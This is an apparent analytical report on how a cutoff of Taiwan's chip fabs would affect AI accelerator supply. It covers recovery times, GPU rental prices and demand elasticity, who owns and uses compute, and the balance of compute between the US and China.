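A failed invasion could still put the fabs out of action. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, 2023) reports 24 war games of a Chinese invasion. Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the invasion in most of them, but Taiwan's economy was in ruins afterwards.

Neither side is likely to destroy the fabs on purpose. China needs their output, and more than half of Taiwan's chip exports go there, according to Vision of Humanity. Some American writers have suggested that Taiwan threaten to demolish the fabs to deter an invasion. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that this would work, because Chinese leaders care about Taiwan for reasons other than chips and the Taiwanese government would be wrecking its own economy while it still hoped to win. Demolition could also damage morale and give America less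 reason to help.

The fabs could still become unusable without anyone ordering their destruction. Bloomberg Economics points out that many military targets are close to industrial areas, so even accurate missiles could damage fabs. Cyberattacks could cut their power and water. Yadav and Reason consider sabotage more credible than demolition, because workers could contaminate the optics of an EUV machine or ruin photomasks, the patterned plates used to print chips. Individual engineers might do this even if the government told them not to.

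An intact fab would also need people who could run it. Much of what TSMC's engineers know has never been written down, and many of them might flee, refuse to work or stay away after the war. ASML and other foreign toolmakers would probably stop sending parts and staff to a fab under Chinese control. China's own engineers might keep some lines running for a while, but EUV machines would be especially hard to maintain. Bloomberg adds that Washington might extend its export controls to the whole island.

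Buyers outside China would therefore probably lose Taiwan's output in an invasion, even if most of the fab buildings survived. The surviving buildings would matter a great deal later if Taiwan remained independent and the engineers came back, because restarting damaged fabs could take months or a few years, while replacing all of them would take much longer.

### How long a recovery would take

Estimates of recovery time range from about 20 months for rivals to catch up with TSMC to 15 years of depressed output. The range is wide partly because the estimates cover different kinds of recovery.

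The first replacement accelerators could realistically be ready in 20 months. Adapting a design to Samsung's or Intel's process would take at least a year and making the chips another five to seven months, for a total of at least 17 to 19 months. This estimate assumes that the rivals' engineers can get good yields quickly, that their existing machines are enough and that customers will pay whatever it costs. Wei estimates that moving to another manufacturer takes much longer, about five years. Wei has an interest in making TSMC sound hard to replace, but moves between manufacturers have often gone badly.

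Even successfully moving production to TSMC's competitors wouldn't restore the old volume. TSMC has about 90% of leading-edge capacity, which left its competitors with roughly 21,000 wafers a month in late 2025. If all of those wafers went to accelerators as efficient as the B300, with the same yields, they would provide about 13 million H100e a year, or around 30% of the world's output at the end of 2026. That would leave none of those wafers for phones or PCs.

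Returning to the old volume would require new fabs and new machines, and Cancian says that comparable fabs elsewhere could take a decade to build. Yadav and Reason say that TSMC owns half of ASML's machines. If ASML had delivered 350 EUV machines and could make 60 a year, replacing TSMC's 175 would take almost three years of its entire production. ASML would probably expand, but it depends on many specialised suppliers. Once the machines arrived, engineers would still have to install them and raise yields. TSMC's first Arizona fab reached volume production about four and a half years after the company announced the project, even with help from experienced staff from Taiwan.

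The 15-year estimate assumes a much wider collapse, in which chip production falls to the level of the early 2000s, replacing Taiwan's industry costs trillions of dollars, and rebuilding its know-how takes decades. That cost no longer seems prohibitive, since AI companies were on course to spend close to $1 trillion on chips and data centres in 2026 alone, and Vision of Humanity counts more than $450 billion of private investment prompted by America's 2022 chip subsidy law. The fall in production is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's figures, which show that 38% of the most advanced logic chips and 69% of less advanced ones come from outside Taiwan. Output could fall that far only if other fabs stopped too, perhaps for lack of Taiwanese materials.

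The loss of engineers is the most credible reason to expect a very long recovery. TSMC has around 73,000 employees, and Yadav and Reason suggest that evacuating a small group with rare skills would be more practical than evacuating everyone. If many of those people reached Arizona, Japan or South Korea, accelerator output could perhaps regain its 2026 level in about five years, though a decade would be more likely if few did.

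Wear would matter much more over five years than in a one-year cutoff. Without replacements, the 53 million H100e sold by the end of 2026 would shrink in that time to about 46 million at 3% annual attrition, or 33 million at 9%.

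## Price records: what a shock would do to accelerator prices and cloud rents

During a cutoff, a company that needed computing power would have to buy used accelerators, draw on remaining warehouse stock, or rent. The price record for AI chips goes back to 2023 and covers two shortages with a long fall in rents between them. The number of accelerators grew throughout, so the record doesn't include a loss of supply. Estimating what a cutoff would do to rents also requires knowing how readily buyers cut back when prices rise.

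### Buying, contracts, on-demand and spot

Nvidia negotiates the price of new chips with its customers and delivers them months later. If production stopped, customers waiting for orders would probably get fewer chips rather than pay more. Prices of used chips could react much faster. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) describes one resale market that opened in July. The price of a used chip depends on the rent its owner expects it to earn, so it could jump on the day of the news, before anyone ran short of computing power. An H100 rented all year at $2.35 an hour earns about $20,600. If owners expected rents to triple for a year, the chip would be worth about $41,000 more to them, an increase well above the average price of a new one in 2025.

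Most rental spending is under contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes AI labs signing four- and five-year deals for clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs or more. A shock would not change those rents until the deals ended. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because both customers without long deals and large labs that need extra capacity use it.

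On-demand customers rent machines at a posted price and can start and stop whenever they like. Providers rarely change that price, so in a sudden shortage they run out of machines before they raise it. Spot customers rent spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice, and spot prices move most freely.

Sources differ on which price moves first. Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog post, says spot prices move about 90 days before contract prices, but doesn't explain where that figure comes from. SemiAnalysis finds that posted prices often change only after contract prices have. Both could be right, since a posted on-demand price is not a spot price.

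After a cutoff, prices for long contracts might well move first. The installed accelerators would still be working on the first day, and 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that nobody can store an hour of computing the way traders store oil. A company worried about next year would gain nothing by renting more machines today unless it could keep them, so it would try to sign a longer contract.

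### The H100's rental record

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* has the longest public price series for a single chip. The table gives selected H100 rents in dollars per GPU-hour, with ranges that cover the middle half of prices.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
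| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

Rents fell for two years as supply caught up with the first rush for AI chips. The midpoint for one-year H100 contracts then rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In late 2025 most observers had expected H100 rents to keep falling, because the newer Blackwell chips did the same work more cheaply. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

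CNAS wrote in May 2026 that an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. By SemiAnalysis's one-year figures, the rent was barely higher than in the spring of 2024, when the range was $2.20–2.50, and no higher than in 2023.

Rents were volatile in the autumn. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that H100 rents reached $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, on an index from the trading platform Ornn. By mid-October, an index of completed rentals was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026).

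The evidence on GPU rents from late November is mixed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 and reports weekly gains for the H100 and H200 too. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus that had built up in recent weeks. If that surplus is real, buyers would use up the unsold servers before a cutoff starting now raised rents much.

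### How the indices work and why quotes differ

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, notes that two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without either knowing it. In the spring of 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market. Ornn's index for the same chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 between early March and late April, so Amazon's price was roughly three to six times as high.

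Some of the difference comes from what the renter gets. A quote may cover one GPU for an hour or thousands for a year, with or without fast networking, storage and technical support. SemiAnalysis's contract prices are based on the customer paying 25% in advance, which lowers the rate. The rest of the difference comes from poor information. Tunguz found that the gap between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers more than doubled between September 2025 and April 2026, as only some providers charged a premium for scarcity.

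For its one-year series, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and customers every month and checks their answers against actual deals, some of which it arranged. It has a commercial interest in this market because it also sells price data to investors, but few others see the private contracts. Its composite index is an hourly average of prices from many clouds and marketplaces, weighted toward the large clouds. The software rejects implausible jumps and, if a provider's price is missing, reuses the last one for a while.

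The composite was a poor indicator of shortage in early 2026. It fell slightly between October and March while one-year contract prices rose by 38% and on-demand machines sold out. Much of this is probably due to large clouds that seldom change their prices. In a cutoff, the index could likewise stay flat even if nothing was left to rent at the listed price.

Prices in China are even harder to observe. An analyst at Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting company, described deals there as scattered and prices as opaque, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). SMM's new index converts rents for Nvidia and Huawei chips into H100-equivalent units (SMM, 2026).

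### What the rise in H100 rents shows

An old chip normally loses value when a better one comes out. If its rent rises instead, buyers want more computing than the new chips can provide. The September prices fit this explanation. A B200 rented for $6.75 an hour on Ornn's index, or $2.70 per H100e at about 2.5 H100e per chip. Renters paid a fifth more per unit of computing for the H100. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips were turning to the H100.

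This was a demand shock, though, so the record can't directly show what a loss of supply would do. If the world's stock was growing 2.6-fold a year, it grew by about 49% in the five months in which one-year rents rose by 38%, so demand must have grown even faster. How much faster depends on how strongly buyers respond to prices, which is what we would want to learn from the record. If a 1% rise in rents makes buyers want 1% less, the amount they would have rented at a constant price roughly doubled in those five months. If they respond half as strongly, that amount grew by 75%.

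There was also a small supply effect. When memory became expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new sites. SemiAnalysis doesn't estimate how much capacity this removed, so the supply effect's share of the rise in rents is unknown.

### How high rents could go

Economists measure buyers' response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity demanded falls when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then:

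*rent ÷ rent without the shock = (stock ÷ stock without the shock)^(−1 ÷ elasticity)*

The table applies this to different losses of supply.

| Stock compared with trend | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (deliveries stop for three months) | 1.05 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 81% (output falls by 30% for a year) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 37% (one-year cutoff, 2.6-fold growth) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
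| 30% (one-year cutoff, 3.3-fold growth) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 11 |

These multiples compare rents with what they would have been on the same date without the shock, not with today's rents. One-year H100 contracts became about a third cheaper between late 2023 and late 2024. If rents would have fallen by another third without the shock, a multiple of 3.3 would mean only 2.2 times today's rent, or about $6 an hour for an H100 that now rents for $2.74.

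The 11-fold case is hard to believe for the market as a whole, because buyers would together pay 3.3 times as much as they would have without the shock, for 30% of the computing. At an elasticity of 1, their total spending wouldn't change.

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity for AI accelerators. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, looked for an estimate for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI computing, and found only studies of cloud virtual machines. One put the elasticity at 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013. A more recent study found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of machines, and another found about 0.5. With the stock at 30% of trend, these estimates imply rents of 2.7 to 11 times the no-shock level. The estimates come from markets where buyers could usually get more machines by paying for them, so they are weak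 evidence about a market where no more exist.

A natural experiment on the rental marketplace vast.ai more closely resembles a supply loss. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) estimates that miners of a new cryptocurrency took about 740 of the site's roughly 2,000 budget GPU machines. The median price of budget GPUs rose by 38%. Prices of data-centre GPUs, which the miners mostly left alone, rose by 15%, so the paper attributes the 23-percentage-point difference to mining.

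The paper interprets the episode as showing an elasticity close to 1, but it compares the rise in price with the rise in the share of machines in use, from 57% to 94%, which doesn't give the elasticity of demand. If miners account for all 37 percentage points, they took only idle machines, and other users were still renting as many as before. Still, prices rose noticeably before the machines ran out. On-demand H100s had already sold out by February 2026, so much less spare capacity would have been available if a cutoff had come then.

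SemiAnalysis argues that demand is fairly inelastic for now because AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so users would keep using them even if rents rose a long way. This may be true of its own programmers. But elasticity depends on the least valuable uses, which users would drop first, and a high average return doesn't show how many uses are barely worth their cost. Over a year, companies could also switch to smaller models. For a full one-year cutoff, rents of about two to four times the no-shock level seem easier to defend than the higher figures, provided demand for AI doesn't weaken.

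### What could hold rents down

A war over Taiwan could also reduce demand. Suppose a recession and a collapse in AI investment halved the amount of computing buyers wanted at any given price. A stock at 30% of trend would then be 60% of what they wanted at the no-shock rent, and at an elasticity of 1, rents would be 1.7 times the no-shock level instead of 3.3 times. If demand fell by 70%, rents would stay at the no-shock level.

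Tighter credit could have the same effect without a war, because AI companies that lack their own cash can't bid up rents if they can't borrow. In *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley (2026) argued in October that lenders had stopped financing companies that could repay only if computing prices held up. Elon Musk said much the same, though SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs and would gain if smaller rivals couldn't borrow.

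Existing contracts would slow the rise in what companies pay. If every renter had a three-year contract and a third of them ended each year, only a third of rents would have changed after one year. With new contracts at 3.3 times the old rate, the average rent would be 1.8 times as high. A company looking for new capacity would still face the full increase, or more if renters with old contracts kept every machine. Subletting reduces this problem by giving those renters a reason to release machines they value less. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis had already heard of renters subletting parts of their clusters.

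AI companies can also ration service to their own customers. CNAS lists tighter usage limits, smaller models and lower-quality service among the ways they cope with a shortage, and each reduces the number of accelerators a company needs to rent. A government could cap rents to hold down the official price, but that wouldn't add any accelerators, so providers would have to choose among customers by some means other than price. Some large providers already do this to some extent and have stopped renting out single servers.

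### Hoarding

In early 2026, customers who had on-demand machines kept them even as prices rose. This was sensible for each customer, because anyone who gave up a GPU might not get another. AI labs also renewed leases on their old H100 clusters while they waited for new ones, which kept those chips off the market for shorter contracts. Cloud companies expected prices to rise further and rushed to order more hardware.

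If a hoarder keeps its machines busy, the world has as much computing as before, but newcomers find less to rent. Idle machines reduce the total. If owners and renters kept 10% of the surviving accelerators idle as a reserve, a stock at 30% of trend would provide as much computing as one at 27%. Rents would rise to 3.7 times the no-shock level at an elasticity of 1, and to almost 14 times at 0.5. Idleness would be very expensive at those rents, so it is most likely in the first weeks, when nobody would know how long the cutoff would last.

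Hoarding also makes prices less informative, because a few deals set the index when most machines are tied up. In the 30 days before 정's report, the H100 rent moved between around $2.50 and more than $3 without any supply cutoff.

### Who would gain and who would lose

Owners of working accelerators would gain, and the oldest chips could gain most in proportion to their value, because their owners might otherwise have switched them off. Cloud companies with many H100s and short contracts would benefit most, as SemiAnalysis found in the 2026 shortage. A company that had rented out its whole fleet for five years would have to wait to raise its prices. Cloud companies that were expanding could lose money, because they might be paying for buildings and power connections without having the chips to use them.

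Renters whose contracts were about to expire would be hit hardest. University researchers can afford little more than they pay now. CNAS reports that Congress approved $30 million to continue the National AI Research Resource through the 2026 fiscal year. The program gives American researchers access to computing. If all of the money were spent on H100s, it would rent about 1,460 of them for a year at $2.35 an hour, or about 440 at 3.3 times that price.

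Futures on GPU rents would only partly protect AI developers from a shock. The exchange company CME planned to launch futures on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October but didn't expect regulatory approval in time, according to Campbell in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. A developer could use these futures to limit its costs, but they would pay out in cash, and a developer with cash could still find every provider sold out.

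A chip shortage would mostly make lenders that hold chips as collateral safer, because it would push rents up. The usual danger for these lenders is a fall in rents like the one between 2023 and 2025, when the H100 composite lost 57%. In August 2026, for example, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years to buy hardware, against customer contracts that average about three years (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). For the last two years of the loan, repayment depends partly on what the chips can earn from new customers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, puts the loan at 70% of the GPUs' cost, with a guarantee from CoreWeave itself.

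Scarce chips are good collateral only if somebody can run them. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion loan to xAI whose lenders may take over its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster and rent it out if the company defaults. The lenders would need engineers who knew the machines, and those engineers could leave. Lenders who valued chips at crisis prices would also face a large loss once the fabs recovered, because those chips would then compete with a new supply of faster ones.

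## Ownership data: which companies and countries would hold the remaining compute

The best guide to who would have computing power in the first months of a cutoff is who has it now. On the first day, every chip would stay with its owner and most renters would still have a contract. Only a minority of accelerators would be on the market, and those would go to whoever could pay the high rents.

### The owners

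Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five American "hyperscalers", run the world's largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, with almost 4 million of it in its own TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the five together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist GPU clouds, had about 850,000 H100e, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had about 550,000. Chinese companies had just over 5% of the total, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rented abroad.

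Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't publish sales by customer. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised its 2025 estimate to 13%. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainiums to Amazon and all Huawei accelerators to China.

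The method can produce mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that about 1 million H100e of Oracle's chips, 5% of the world's total, were counted twice until a correction in April. A bigger problem is that the data stop at the end of 2025. If the world's total grew from 20 million to 53 million H100e during 2026, the data omit more than 60% of the chips that a cutoff would now freeze in place. Nvidia's smaller customers were increasing their purchases faster than the hyperscalers around the turn of the year, which would lower the 71% figure. Google's surge in TPUs would raise it, except for any that Broadcom sells directly to Anthropic.

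### The users

Many companies that depend on accelerators own hardly any. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, while Google and Meta use much of their hardware for work outside their AI labs. Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five best-equipped developers were using in December 2025, drawing mostly on power capacity, spending and data-centre records.

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% range |
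|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million H100e. That was 22% of the world's running capacity if chips start running one quarter after their sale, and just under 30% if they take two quarters. These figures exclude the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Epoch AI thinks including those chips could add as much as five percentage points.

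The rest of the world's capacity has many uses. Google says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its capacity for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Smaller labs, open-weight models, robotics and biology account for some of the remainder, though nobody has a full breakdown.

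### What a contract would be worth

Google and Meta would have the most freedom in a cutoff, because they could move chips to their AI labs without anyone's permission. They would lose advertising revenue or cloud customers by doing so, and advertising funds much of their AI spending.

A lab that rents would keep its present machines until its contracts ended, but its growth would be much less secure. Based on forecasts of its power supply, OpenAI could be using about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, and it would need about as many again for its 2027 plans. After a cutoff, the second 7 million would have to come from other users, which is more than all five developers in the table combined were using a year earlier. A contract for future capacity wouldn't help much if the cloud company never received the chips, and many commercial contracts excuse a supplier that can't deliver because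 of a war or disaster.

Some AI labs rent computing power from their competitors. Anthropic rents from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal suggests computing power can move quickly to whichever lab earns the most from it, even when a rival owns the machines. But SpaceXAI could expect to buy newer chips for itself. In a long cutoff, an owner couldn't replace the chips it rented out, and might refuse to renew the lease at any price.

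Legal ownership can also be unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some SpaceXAI data centres and that a company's chips may be collateral for its loans. Its figures show who controls the chips in normal times, but someone else might control them after a default.

### How Nvidia chose between customers in March 2026

Any accelerators still being produced would gradually change who held the world's compute, and their designers would have a large say in who got them. Nvidia has already made one such choice, over the H200. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let China buy the chip, and Nvidia restarted production. By early March it had made about 250,000 of them, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), but it was still waiting for Beijing to approve the imports. Nvidia then stopped production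 and gave the TSMC capacity to its next generation of chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*, which relays a Financial Times report. CNAS adds that OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already placed firm orders for those newer chips. Within weeks, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that H200 production for China would restart.

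This is the best recorded case of a designer moving scarce capacity from one country's buyers to another's. No government ordered the switch, although licensing on both sides had made the Chinese orders uncertain. A person familiar with the decision said Nvidia had to go with what it could be certain of selling. The episode is good evidence that firm orders get priority in a shortage and that a designer can change course in weeks. Because Nvidia planned to return to the H200 so soon, it doesn't show much about whether the company prefers American buyers.

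Other buyers stood to lose more computing power than a count of the chips would show. An H200 uses six stacks of memory, and the newer B200 uses eight of the same kind. If memory supply limits production, 100,000 H200s displace 75,000 B200s. The Institute for Progress calculates that American buyers then lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains from each H200.

Purchasing power would matter too, but mostly through orders placed before the shock. Nvidia had reportedly booked more than half of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity for 2026. A rich company that tried to order only after a cutoff could outbid others for used chips or short rentals, but it would have trouble buying new chips because TSMC and Nvidia would already have committed their supply to earlier customers.

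### Governments as allocators

The US government has begun to set rules on which buyers get chips first. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 limits exports to China to half the number shipped to US customers, and requires sellers to show that American buyers won't wait longer as a result. Institute for Progress researchers estimate that the cap would allow exports of 787,000 to one million H200s. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the possible total as high as two million.

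The test about American buyers could be stricter than the cap. The Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock of H200s to China would deprive Americans of chips, because few Americans were buying new H200s, but strong evidence that making more H200s would. After a cutoff, Americans would buy even the existing stock, so almost every export to China would fail the test.

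The Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods, so a president could in principle use priority orders to tell American cloud companies whose work to run first. This could affect far more computing power than an order to the Arizona fabs, since about three-quarters of the world's AI capacity is in the United States. Such an order would probably favour the military and intelligence agencies, but it is unclear whether it would also favour a particular AI lab.

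China's government also allocates chips, sometimes by refusing them. After the United States lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of it, and China's slow approval of the H200 helped send that capacity to American customers. China would presumably stop holding back imports if foreign chips became impossible to get.

### How much compute China has

The 5% share in the ownership data understates how much compute Chinese companies can use. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source ChinaTalk could find.

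| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented outside China | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total of about 2.8 million H100e is about 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A colleague at ChinaTalk also estimated about 2.8 million, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The agreement gives the figure some support, but both ranges are wide enough that it could be partly luck.

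Smuggling is one of the least certain parts of the ownership data. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure blends two estimates. The first adds up the alleged cases in indictments and news reports, which come to nearly 300,000 H100e, and scales them up, assuming that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of what gets through. The second is based on the number of dealers in China and how many chips each one sells. If the true detection rate is 10%, the total is much larger.

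A cutoff would make smuggling more profitable by raising prices in China, but it would also make it harder. With no new chips to divert, smugglers would have to find used machines, whose owners would have strong reasons to keep them. A single missing rack would also be easier to notice. The most likely sources would be small cloud companies in Asia, which seem to have handled much of the trade already.

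The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are the most exposed. Many are in South-East Asia, including a large Oracle site in Malaysia that serves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American rules generally allow such rentals. In a war over Taiwan, the American government would probably end them, and China would lose more than a third of its computing power even if it kept every chip inside its borders. An earthquake that stopped Taiwan's fabs would not cause this loss.

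### What each country could make without Taiwan

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's on the central estimate, and 6% at most.

Some of Huawei's output still depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI thinks about 430,000 of the chips will be Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and another 80,000 will be a newer design with smuggled HBM. It expects the stockpile to run out this year. The remaining chips, about a million, use Chinese memory. Each is equivalent to roughly half an H100, so together they come to about 500,000 H100e, a reasonable guess at what Huawei could make in a year without foreign memory.

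Three-quarters of those million chips don't contain HBM. They appear to use a slower kind of memory, designed for phones, that the Chinese company CXMT already makes in large quantities. Such chips are better suited to processing a request than to generating the answer, which requires the chip to fetch the model's data repeatedly. If we count only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. The increase is small because, although Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM should shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold over that period, its advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow from threefold to ninefold as its chips improve.

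Even the small HBM figure may be too high. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source. Chinese reports are more optimistic. Ma (2026) writes in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, published in the state-run Global Times, that Huawei has brought its next Ascend chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. A new design would raise output only if Huawei could get the memory for it.

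Logic chip production would constrain both China and the United States. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's 3 nm process, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at the equivalent of 5 nm or worse until at least 2030. But SMIC's fabs are in China and already make AI chips. The United States has better fabs, run by TSMC in Arizona and by Intel, but little packaging capacity is ready for them, and Intel has no current Nvidia or Google design to make. American buyers would have a large advantage in memory as long as South Korea could keep shipping, since SK Hynix and Samsung could supply far more HBM than the Arizona fab could use.

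### Who would gain from a Taiwan cutoff

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay about how a war could upset AI forecasts, gives arguments for and against the United States keeping its lead. The argument for is that China also gets much of its computing power from Taiwan, through imported, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, and a war would close those routes. Huawei itself has relied on dies from TSMC. China would then be left with a much smaller stock and weaker chips.

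The opposing argument is that China's stock of compute would keep growing while the American stock did not. Fighting around Taiwan would not necessarily stop fabs in Shanghai or Beijing, and the United States might be unwilling to bomb them. Losing legal imports would also hurt China less than it once would have. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, analysts expect Chinese companies to supply nearly all of their home market.

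The essay's author thinks the answer depends on how fast American production grows compared with Chinese production, and asks for someone to model it. For example, suppose that at the end of 2026 the United States has 40 million H100e, three-quarters of the world's total, and China has 4 million within its borders. The Chinese figure is a rough sum of the 1.8 million or so there at the end of 2025, Huawei's output, and a little over a million for other Chinese chips, smuggling and H200s. Suppose also that both stocks lose 3% a year. The ten-to-one American lead then shrinks whenever the United States adds fewer than ten H100e for each one that China adds.

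| New chips for the United States | New chips for China | American lead after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 million a year | 8.9 to 1 | 7.1 to 1 |
| None | 0.5 million, doubling each year | 8.9 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |
| 4 million a year | 0.5 million, doubling each year | 9.8 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| 4 million, doubling each year | 0.5 million, doubling each year | 9.8 to 1 | 9.0 to 1 |

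Four million is about a tenth of the world's production rate at the end of 2026, which is generous for the first year without Taiwan. The assumption that China's output doubles each year fits Epoch AI's forecast fairly well. If Nvidia's output had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 1% of it in 2028 would have been about 1.4 million H100e, compared with the 1 million that the table gives China for that year.

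The United States would probably keep its lead over China for the first year or two. Even with no new American chips for three years, it would have five times as much computing power as China. But the lead would shrink, and it would shrink more the longer American production took to recover.

A cutoff would also keep the American lead over China from widening, even if the present lead hardly changed. Without a cutoff, the American stock would reach about 103 million H100e by the end of 2027. China would need more than 10 million to keep the ratio at ten to one, and it has no obvious way to get them.

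Several things could change these numbers. H100e overstates the usable compute of Chinese chips, because their less mature software wastes more of their rated speed. But it understates how well the H20, which makes up almost half of China's legal imports, runs trained models. Smuggled chips might fail sooner without Nvidia's support. Either side could also attack the other's fabs with cyberattacks or even missiles, and if both stopped making chips, the larger American stock would matter more.

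The essay also raises the possibility that China would use Taiwan's output as leverage, and that the United States would loosen its export controls or give up some chipmaking technology to end a blockade. Such a settlement could improve China's position more than several years of Huawei's output.

### Other countries, universities and small firms

Most other governments control little computing power. Nvidia says that "sovereign AI", its name for projects that countries promote to build their own capacity, brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Private companies own many of these sites, but a government could still give its own hospitals or researchers priority on machines within its borders, which it couldn't do with capacity rented abroad.

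American companies also build data centres in allied countries, and CNAS wants Washington to keep encouraging this because it gives those companies more places to put their chips. After a cutoff, there would be few new chips to install, and the same companies would have to decide whether to serve foreign or American customers first. Allies that supply the chip industry would have much more bargaining power than countries that only buy chips. South Korea makes most of the world's HBM, and the Netherlands is home to ASML.

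Small firms get much of their computing from the dozens of specialist GPU clouds. These clouds may own most of the roughly one-quarter of Nvidia's installed capacity that Epoch AI can't assign to a large company or to China. But larger companies are already renting from them too. Microsoft passes some of the capacity it rents on to its own customers, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all rent from CoreWeave. If chip supplies were cut off, a small firm's supplier could easily find a larger customer to replace it when the lease came up for renewal.

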